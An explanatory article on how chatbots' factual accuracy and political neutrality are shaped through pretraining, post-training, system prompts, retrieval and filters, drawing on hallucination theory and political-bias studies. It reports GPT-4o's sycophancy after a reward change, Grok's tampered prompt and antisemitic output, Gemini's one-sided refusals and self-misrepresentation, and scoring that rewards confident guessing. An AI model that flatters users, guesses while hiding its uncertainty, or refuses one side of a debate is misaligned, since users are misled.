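# How language models are made more accurate and politically neutral

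## The parts of a chatbot that can be adjusted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have built around such models. Many people use them to look up facts and think through public questions, so it matters whether their answers are accurate and treat the sides of a political dispute fairly. Both accuracy and fairness depend on the model's first training, later training, written instructions that the user usually doesn't see, documents from the web, and ordinary software around the model. Different people control these parts, and some parts take far longer to change than others.

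A user might ask a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known person. That question has a single right answer, which may not appear anywhere in the text the model learned from. A user might also ask, "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs, and should it be raised?" The first half of this question is about evidence, and the second half is about what a government ought to do.

### Training

When someone asks a chatbot the minimum-wage question, much of the answer depends on work that the developer finished months earlier. That work starts with a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* gives the example of "peanut butter and", which such a model learns is more likely to be followed by "jelly" than by "shoelace". The model learns patterns rather than storing records, so it can't look up a fact as a database would. Developers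 also let it pick a slightly less likely word now and then, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

The developer's choices shape even the base model. Google filters the training text for quality, removes material likely to lead to output that violates its policies, and tests different mixtures of data on smaller models first. Only the developer can change the base model, and it is the slowest part to change because it requires a new training run. Outsiders can see little of this process. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, though the researchers had also made several indicators stricter. Training data remained opaque, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such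 as its size and architecture.

A base model might respond to the minimum-wage question by writing more exam questions, because such a text could well continue that way. Post-training, which covers all later training that shapes how the model answers, makes it reply to the question instead. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. (Fine-tuning in general means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller body of text.) The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the developer's system gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

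The reward can come from many sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are included. A developer can use the reward to encourage correct or balanced answers, but can also reward something else by mistake.

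Companies update a model's post-training more often than its base training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, without changing the model's name. Outsiders may learn of such a change only from the model's answers. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't proactively announced it. It later admitted that its release notes gave too little information.

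### The system prompt

The product places a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation, in front of the minimum-wage question. The developer or the company that deploys the model writes these instructions, and might use them to give recent information, set a tone or ask for balance on political topics. The system prompt changes the text the model receives but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

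The system prompt is very quick to change. When OpenAI decided that its April 2025 update had gone wrong, it changed the prompt late on Sunday night to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

Because a prompt can be changed quickly, one person can also easily use it to alter a chatbot's behavior. xAI said that someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI responded by publishing its prompts.

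Most companies had not published their system prompts by November 2025. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic and xAI had published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclosed none for their leading systems. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still described Anthropic's openness about prompts and behaviour specifications as leading the industry in July 2026.

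Even when a company publishes its system prompts, users can't always read the exact instructions behind an answer. Anthropic states in *System prompts* that it publishes one version for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison didn't find that line in the company's published prompt history, which xAI was updating by hand.

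### Search, filters and the interface

Many chatbots also use retrieval: the system fetches documents, often through a web search, and the model draws on them in its answer. For the minimum-wage question, it might fetch a recent study or a news report. For the birthday, it might find a page that states the date, which training on other text could not supply. Google notes that errors can still enter if the search query is poor, or if the model misreads the results or uses them badly in its answer. The developer decides when the system searches and which sources it favours, but doesn't write most of the pages. Someone who edits a web page can therefore change a chatbot's answer within the day, without any action by the developer. Users can inspect retrieval more easily than training if the product shows its sources.

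A fixed control is a rule in the product's software, outside the model's weights, that blocks, redirects or adds to answers. It may act on the question before it reaches the model or on the answer before it reaches the user. According to Google, Gemini drafts several answers, a safety check removes those that break policy, and the system ranks the rest and shows the best one. A developer can change a fixed control about as fast as any other software.

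A filter can create a slant that the model didn't have. Google acknowledges that Gemini may wrongly decline a question about one side of an issue and answer the same question about the other. Users usually can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model's training.

The last part is the interface, where users have some control. *Intellectual freedom by design* (OpenAI, 2025) describes settings for ChatGPT's tone and for standing instructions, on top of a default that the company calls objective. OpenAI says these settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. This is an aim, since the model takes a user's instructions into account when it writes, and they could affect what it presents as fact.

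A model can also reach people through products that its developer doesn't run. Other companies send text to Claude through an API (a connection for software), where Anthropic's updates to its own system prompt don't apply. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), these customers needn't follow the company's standards of political balance and may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Developers have even less control once they release a model's weights for download. The user or the hosting service then chooses the system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier round of its survey, and can fine-tune the model further. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model is neutral without specifying the product.

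Users can't get around the secrecy by asking the chatbot about its settings. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including when a user asks how Google trained it.

Large customers have more leverage over vendors. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told US federal agencies what to request when they buy language models. The minimum is a usage policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance may ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, about system prompts and filters, and about anything a reseller has added. These cover most of the steps in the minimum-wage example above. Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors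 to hand over sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

### What makes an answer accurate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such a plausible but false statement a hallucination.

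The model had another option, which was to say that it didn't know. A factual question therefore has three possible outcomes: the answer is correct, it is wrong, or the model abstains. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions that uses these grades, under the names "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compared two of its smaller models on that test:

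| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy usually means the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and by that measure the older o4-mini narrowly beat gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%, so users had much less reason to rely on a definite answer from o4-mini.

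A model can score higher on accuracy by being less honest about its uncertainty, because a guess is sometimes right. A random date has one chance in 365 of matching a birthday, while "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher. Honesty about uncertainty depends on what a model does with the questions it can't answer, and there will always be some. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unlisted birthdays, which neither web search nor a larger model will reveal.

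Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI prefers a correct answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one. This ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on how the model is used. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Abstaining can also go too far, since a model that declined every question would be useless even though it made no errors.

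### What makes an answer neutral

An answer to the minimum-wage question might be inaccurate because it cites a study that doesn't exist. It could also be slanted even if every sentence is true, for example by spending four careful paragraphs on the gains to low-paid workers and then adding only that some businesses object.

Neutrality in this sense describes how answers treat the sides of a dispute. Anthropic calls its version even-handedness, which means giving opposing viewpoints equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This is different from having no opinions, since a chatbot can say it has no political views and still write the lopsided answer above. Google likewise lists failing to show a range of views and wrongly suggesting that it has personal opinions or feelings as two separate problems for Gemini. Refusals need to be counted separately, as Anthropic does, because a model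 that refused both sides would treat them equally without helping either.

A chatbot can be politically neutral without compromising between opposing factual claims. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. To decide what a balanced answer about the minimum wage looks like, the developer must therefore judge how settled the evidence is on its effect on jobs. People disagree about such judgements, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

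### On purpose or unasked

A chatbot's developer may or may not have intended a given behaviour, whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know a birthday, sets out both sides on the minimum wage, invents a date or writes a lopsided essay. Users can check OpenAI's Model Spec to see whether the company intended a behaviour, but the document doesn't show where the behaviour came from. GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering in April 2025 even though the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several deliberate changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to produce this unintended result. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

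A balanced answer that fits the developer's stated aims may come partly from a reward or a line in the system prompt, or the base model may have picked up the habit from encyclopedias and textbooks. To find out which, someone has to compare the model's answers before and after each adjustment. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer has the earlier versions. Outsiders can make the comparison where a company has released the weights of both the base model and the finished one.

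## What a model does before it is steered

Even a base model that has learned its training text well will make up some rare facts. On politics, base models tend to take whichever side the opening words of the prompt suggest. To make a model accurate and neutral, post-training therefore has to do more than teach it to answer questions. Researchers disagree about how much of the political lean in finished chatbots was already in the base model.

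### Errors from error-free text

Some of a model's errors come from false statements in its training text. Base models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the web, and post-training removes some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model would make errors even if all of its training text were true.

The aim of pretraining (the base model's training) is to produce text with the same probabilities as the source of the training text. A model that comes close to this aim has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and many of those are false. A model could avoid errors by declining every question or by copying out its training text, but neither would achieve the aim.

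To work out how often this goes wrong, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We call a statement true if its probability is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then says:

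error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof covers two kinds of sorting mistake. If a falsehood is above the threshold, the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the pile. If true statements are below the threshold, a matching share of a calibrated model's output must also fall below it. There are too few true statements to fill that share at such low probabilities, so most of it is false.

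A model will therefore write falsehoods wherever it can't distinguish them from truths. Spelling follows patterns, so base models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but some models are badly built for it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1, but models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. A better model can fix counting errors, but it can't fix a wrong guess at a birthday that isn't listed anywhere.

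### Facts that appear once

A model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, only by seeing it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data.

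The link comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are for species that appear in it only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be a species that isn't in the log. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but they still provide an estimate of how many others are missing.

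For those missing birthdays, the model can only guess, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. So the expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%. The theorem's guarantee is a little weaker because it allows for bad luck in the sample. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%, with at least 99% probability. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

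These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Birthdays follow no pattern, and there is only one way to write each date.
- All the training statements are true.
- Users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.
- The model is calibrated and has no outside source to consult.

Errors in the data, or several ways of stating each fact, would probably raise the rate. Questions about celebrities would lower it, since their birthdays appear many times in the data.

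The theorem still holds when the training text contains many "I don't know" statements, so adding more of them would not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes close to the theoretical minimum. It memorises every birthday in the data. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source text would for that person, and otherwise picks a random date. The model therefore learns how often writers admit ignorance, but not how to recognise when it lacks the answer.

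The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. It isn't useful for predicting errors about national capitals, which all appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on personal websites, in CVs and in other publications, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

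Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the result, without user questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That rise is half as steep as the simplest reading of the theorem suggests, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models also became less calibrated. Miao and Kearns found the same relationship when they fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies. They warn that the exact numbers vary a lot between models and datasets, so the 20% example is better treated as an illustration than as a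 forecast for a commercial model.

Researchers also made models less calibrated on purpose, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This shifted probability towards facts the models had learned well, and it cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data, but this result is a reason to keep some.

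A calibrated base model hallucinates by default, but not every possible system does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions using only a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

### Confidence before and after post-training

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Pretraining encourages calibration. If a model were 70% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them were right, it could predict the text better just by lowering its confidence, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

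Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this holds for the meaning of whole answers as well as for single words. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 would have low confidence in the three different dates it gave for Kalai's birthday, even though each one looked certain.

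Across four sets of questions and models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this, because their theory expects calibration only when a model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

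OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 support the same conclusion. They show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and clearly less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The newer experiments cover many more models and also test open-ended answers.

Losing calibration isn't always bad for users. Suppose post-training moves a model's probability from random dates to "I don't know". The model no longer matches its training text, so it is less calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but it makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. If post-training instead moves the probability onto a single guessed date, which most benchmarks would reward, the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

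The many answers a base model might give thus contain useful information about its uncertainty, but a user who sees only one of them doesn't get that information.

### Political completions before and after post-training

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on politics, history, science and everyday matters. Some of the continuations were:

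| Opening | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposal for universal health coverage |
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic complex and lists arguments on each side |
| Donald Trump's presidency was | "a disaster for the environment" | Gives the dates of his first term and lists key aspects |
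| The best way to cook a steak is | To sear it and finish it in the oven | Calls it a matter of taste and lists methods |

The base model did not lean consistently left or right. It seems to have continued each sentence as a likely author would. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote in the voice of that conservative think tank, and given "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as "we" on behalf of the civil liberties group. The finished model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

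In earlier work, Tam had also fed the finished version of the model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Tam then fitted a probe, a simple statistical formula that predicts from these numbers whether a tweet's author is a Republican or a Democrat. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

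When Tam applied this probe to the 84 openings, the base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the finished model's ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388. Almost all the finished model's scores were positive, which is supposed to mean Republican, although Tam judged its text to be neutral.

Tam traced most of this offset to the tweets, which added the same constant to every score. Another part came from a formal style, with numbered points and citations, that the finished model often uses. In the tweets that best matched this style, Republicans outnumbered Democrats 18 to 2. So a score can reflect a text's layout as well as its politics.

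The drop in range is also hard to interpret. Tam fitted the probe to the finished model and notes that the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning. The average Democratic and Republican tweets were only about 0.17 apart on this scale, so a range of 1.753 probably reflects much more than partisanship. The difference between the sentences the two versions produced is better evidence that post-training changed the model's political behaviour.

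Tam used a sparse autoencoder to test whether post-training had erased the model's partisan knowledge or only stopped it from showing. This tool breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. Five features matched political content such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. The base model activated these features on some of the 84 openings, while the finished model did not activate them on any.

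Tam then strengthened individual features while the models were writing about federal diversity programs. The base model called the programs "a joke" when Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature and "a moral imperative" when Tam strengthened the progressive one. The finished model described them neutrally both times.

Yet the finished model still distinguishes the parties internally, since the probe worked on it. In Tam's earlier experiments, pushing the model's activations along the probe's whole partisan direction changed its writing, sometimes reversing its stance. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it. Tam suggests that a long conversation revealing the user's politics might reconnect them, but didn't test this.

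The word "disconnected" may be too strong, because the finished model may just have a higher threshold for partisan writing. The pushes it resisted each moved the partisan score by less than 1.5, while an equally large push along the whole direction moved it by 12.

The study also covers only one small model from 2024. Meta post-trained it with example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Companies that use reinforcement learning may get different results, but outsiders can't check this without the models' weights.

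### Political content in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from each dataset and used two language models, with one breaking ties, to label the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only OLMo 3 also had public post-training data.

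| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
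| DPO mix | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. About 2.5% of post-training documents were political, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, but the imbalance was larger in post-training. On a test set of news articles, the labeling method identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the results may understate the imbalance. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed the same tilt in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

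Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, which help voters find the party closest to their views. They worded each statement and its instructions in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and the environment, the models' positions closely tracked those of their training documents, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). OLMo 3's positions leaned in the same direction at every stage of training. Their correlation with the training documents was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

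These correlations are limited evidence about causes. Each rests on only eight policy areas, and the pretraining datasets matched one another so closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, that almost any of them would appear to predict the positions of almost any of the models. Ceron and colleagues stress that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models on different data mixtures.

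### When the lean appears

Other comparisons suggest that post-training has a larger influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave policy questions from a large US election survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the models' answers on the same scale as human respondents' answers. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

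Most of the base models scored near the middle, while all the finished models scored close to strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. Llama moved least because its base version already leaned left, at −1.73. Results on the 2024 questions were similar. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

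An earlier study of older models reached a similar result with different questions. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) used statements from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. They found that base models scored around zero, while finished versions in three open model families leaned left.

But a score near zero doesn't show that a base model is neutral. Faulborn and colleagues put each statement to the models in 30 ways, and the wording largely determined whether a base model looked left-wing or right-wing. One Llama base model leaned moderately left when they asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond". Aldahoul and colleagues found that their base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which averages out to the middle. They had to drop a fourth base model because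 it always chose whichever option came first.

This helps explain the apparent conflict with Ceron and colleagues. Base models follow instructions poorly, and random answers pull an overall score towards zero. A study that reports one score per model could therefore miss a weak lean that is visible within individual policy areas. Ceron and colleagues found a weak lean of this kind in the OLMo 3 base model, though it wasn't statistically significant in two of the eight areas. The model families also differ. It seems most likely that many base models get a faint leftward lean from their data and that post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. Possible reasons include the lopsided examples in OLMo 3's post-training data and the preferences built into rewards.

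Tam's results are harder to reconcile with the others, since the finished Llama model seemed balanced, not left-wing. Tam argues that the format of the questions explains the difference. A model can't give a balanced answer to a survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose", but it can set out both sides when it completes an unfinished sentence. Consistent with this, Aldahoul and colleagues report that several finished models refused to take a position when told to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter.

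Format can't be the whole explanation, because Faulborn and colleagues let the models answer freely in nearly all their tests and still found that the finished versions leaned left. But they presented a political statement and usually asked for a response to it or an opinion on it, while Tam gave the model the start of a sentence. A finished model might describe both sides of the abortion debate when it can choose its approach, yet agree more often with the left when asked for its opinion.

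## Deciding what counts as accurate and neutral

Post-training can change a model's political leanings substantially, so a developer has to decide what they should be. Several AI companies have published their targets, and since 2025 the US government has had one for the models it buys. These targets call for similar answers to most everyday questions. The hard cases are facts that one party disputes and accurate answers that happen to help one side.

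### The written targets

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a model should be objective by default, but what that means depends on the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so a model should clearly say that slavery is wrong.

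A user, or a company that builds on the model, can override this default with an explicit instruction. This is because OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority, and the rule on objectivity has one of the lower levels. For example, if a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the model should write it.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a list of ideal behaviors for Claude. According to the list, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. It should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, includes most of the same points. It also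 compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public and generally keep their politics to themselves.

In November, Anthropic wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. By January, it wanted Claude to be "rightly seen" that way, as the constitution puts it. People can trust a biased source or distrust an accurate one, so the new wording requires more than a good reputation.

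xAI describes its aim for Grok as truth-seeking. This is mainly a standard of accuracy, and it gives little guidance on questions about values. The researchers behind *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) met a similar gap when they used language models to grade the neutrality of articles in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Grokipedia offered no definition of neutrality, so they based theirs on Wikipedia's. They then repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without any definition, and the results hardly changed. The grader models may already have had an idea of neutrality close to Wikipedia's.

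The US government's target comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. Vought's budget office memo to agencies, M-26-04, quotes the order's two principles. The first is truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Because this rule concerns intent, a lean that a model picked up from its training data would not obviously break it.

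None of these documents describes how models actually behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) found in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the company's models complied with it on 72% to 89% of test prompts. The companies write their own targets, though OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world for their views before one revision.

### The minimum-wage question under each target

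The first half of the question "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs, and should it be raised?" is empirical, but it has no single answer because the effect depends on the size of the increase, local wages and the period studied. The second half depends partly on the first, but it also requires judgments that evidence can't supply about how to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs, higher prices or lower profits, and about whether governments should set wages at all.

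| Target | Does raising it cost jobs? | Should it be raised? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Emphasize the best-supported findings | Give the strongest arguments on each side and take no stance |
| Anthropic | Be accurate and complete, and give several views if there is no consensus | Give balanced information and volunteer no opinion |
| xAI | Report what is true | Truth-seeking alone doesn't settle this |
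| Executive Order 14319 | Be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty if the evidence conflicts | Favor no ideology, unless the user asks for it or can readily see it |

One answer could satisfy all four. It might first state that many studies find few or no job losses from modest minimum wage increases, and that economists disagree more about large ones. It would then give the case for an increase, such as better pay for workers with little bargaining power, and the case against, such as the burden on small businesses, without making a recommendation.

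In OpenAI's own example of a balanced answer, the model is asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. It gives a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of drawbacks and a closing sentence about weighing revenue, economic impact and fairness. The format is fair to both sides, but it mixes facts with values. Whether higher taxes drive wealthy people abroad is an empirical question, but the sample answer presents it as something that opponents suggest. A chatbot using the same style could write that supporters of a higher minimum wage expect few job losses and opponents expect many, without telling the user what the studies found. To follow OpenAI's rule for factual questions as well, the model would have to report the evidence before setting out the two sides.

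The user might then ask for the chatbot's own opinion. OpenAI lets the model say that it has no opinion, or that the topic is complex, and then give arguments from both sides. If the user insists that it pick a side, the model can pretend to flip a coin, and it should add that the choice doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid *unsolicited* opinions, which leaves Claude some room to give one when a user asks.

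Neither company considers refusal neutral. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself an agenda, because it favors the status quo. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of political bias: unjustified refusal, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, and covering one side more than another.

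### False balance and inconvenient facts

Giving both sides equal weight misinforms people when the facts are settled, a mistake often called false balance. If a user asked whether climate change is occurring and the chatbot gave each side an equal paragraph, the user might reasonably conclude that the evidence was evenly divided. OpenAI warns its models against "false neutrality" and wants them to answer plainly when there is no valid opposing view. One of its examples of such a question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

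That case is easy because almost nobody disagrees. Where people do disagree, OpenAI wants a model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but doesn't specify which should count for more when a popular belief has little evidence behind it. Anthropic's test is whether there is "empirical or moral consensus". The result can depend on whose consensus counts, since economists might agree on something that voters still argue about. The executive order refers to "reliable information", and partisans often disagree about which sources are reliable.

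A developer that treats an open question as settled will produce a model that takes a side while appearing only to state facts. If the developer treats a settled question as open, the model will give weak claims more credit than they deserve. Judging individual claims rather than whole topics helps avoid both mistakes. A model can answer fairly confidently about the effects of modest minimum wage increases and much less confidently about the effects of large ones, even though both belong to the same political argument.

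Moral questions need similar judgments. OpenAI's exception for human rights violations works for slavery, where agreement is nearly universal, but less well for abortion, because people on both sides believe a fundamental right is at stake. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on matters some people consider morally wrong.

Accuracy and neutrality can also conflict when a true statement helps one party. A finding that modest minimum wage increases eliminate few jobs would help politicians who want such an increase, while a finding that large increases eliminate many jobs would help their opponents. There is no reason to expect such facts to favor each party equally often, so an accurate model could help one party more overall. A developer could hide this imbalance by softening the inconvenient findings, but that would make the model less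 accurate.

OpenAI mostly resolves this conflict in favor of accuracy. It counts dismissing a user's viewpoint as political bias only when the dismissal goes "beyond factual disagreement", so a model can correct a false claim without being considered biased. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Such premises are common in angry political questions.

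OpenAI also counts selective evidence as bias, even when each fact is right. For example, a chatbot would be biased if it answered the minimum-wage question using only the studies that found large job losses.

### Whose middle?

Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to trust Claude, but what counts as left or right varies by country. Government health coverage for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States, while many European conservatives accept it. A model that took a position midway between Democrats and Republicans would seem right-wing on this issue to many Europeans.

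Both companies started with American politics. Anthropic tested Claude mainly on current US debates, and OpenAI began with US English. OpenAI says its early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. That would help it reuse its list of five kinds of bias there, but what counts as politically neutral may still differ between regions.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) suggests that where a model's neutral point lies depends more on the language it is writing in than on which model it is. Researchers asked 11 models to write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. They located each model's neutral point between two opposing poles, both taken from the same model writing in the same language. On AI regulation, for example, the neutral point varied about three times as much between languages as between models.

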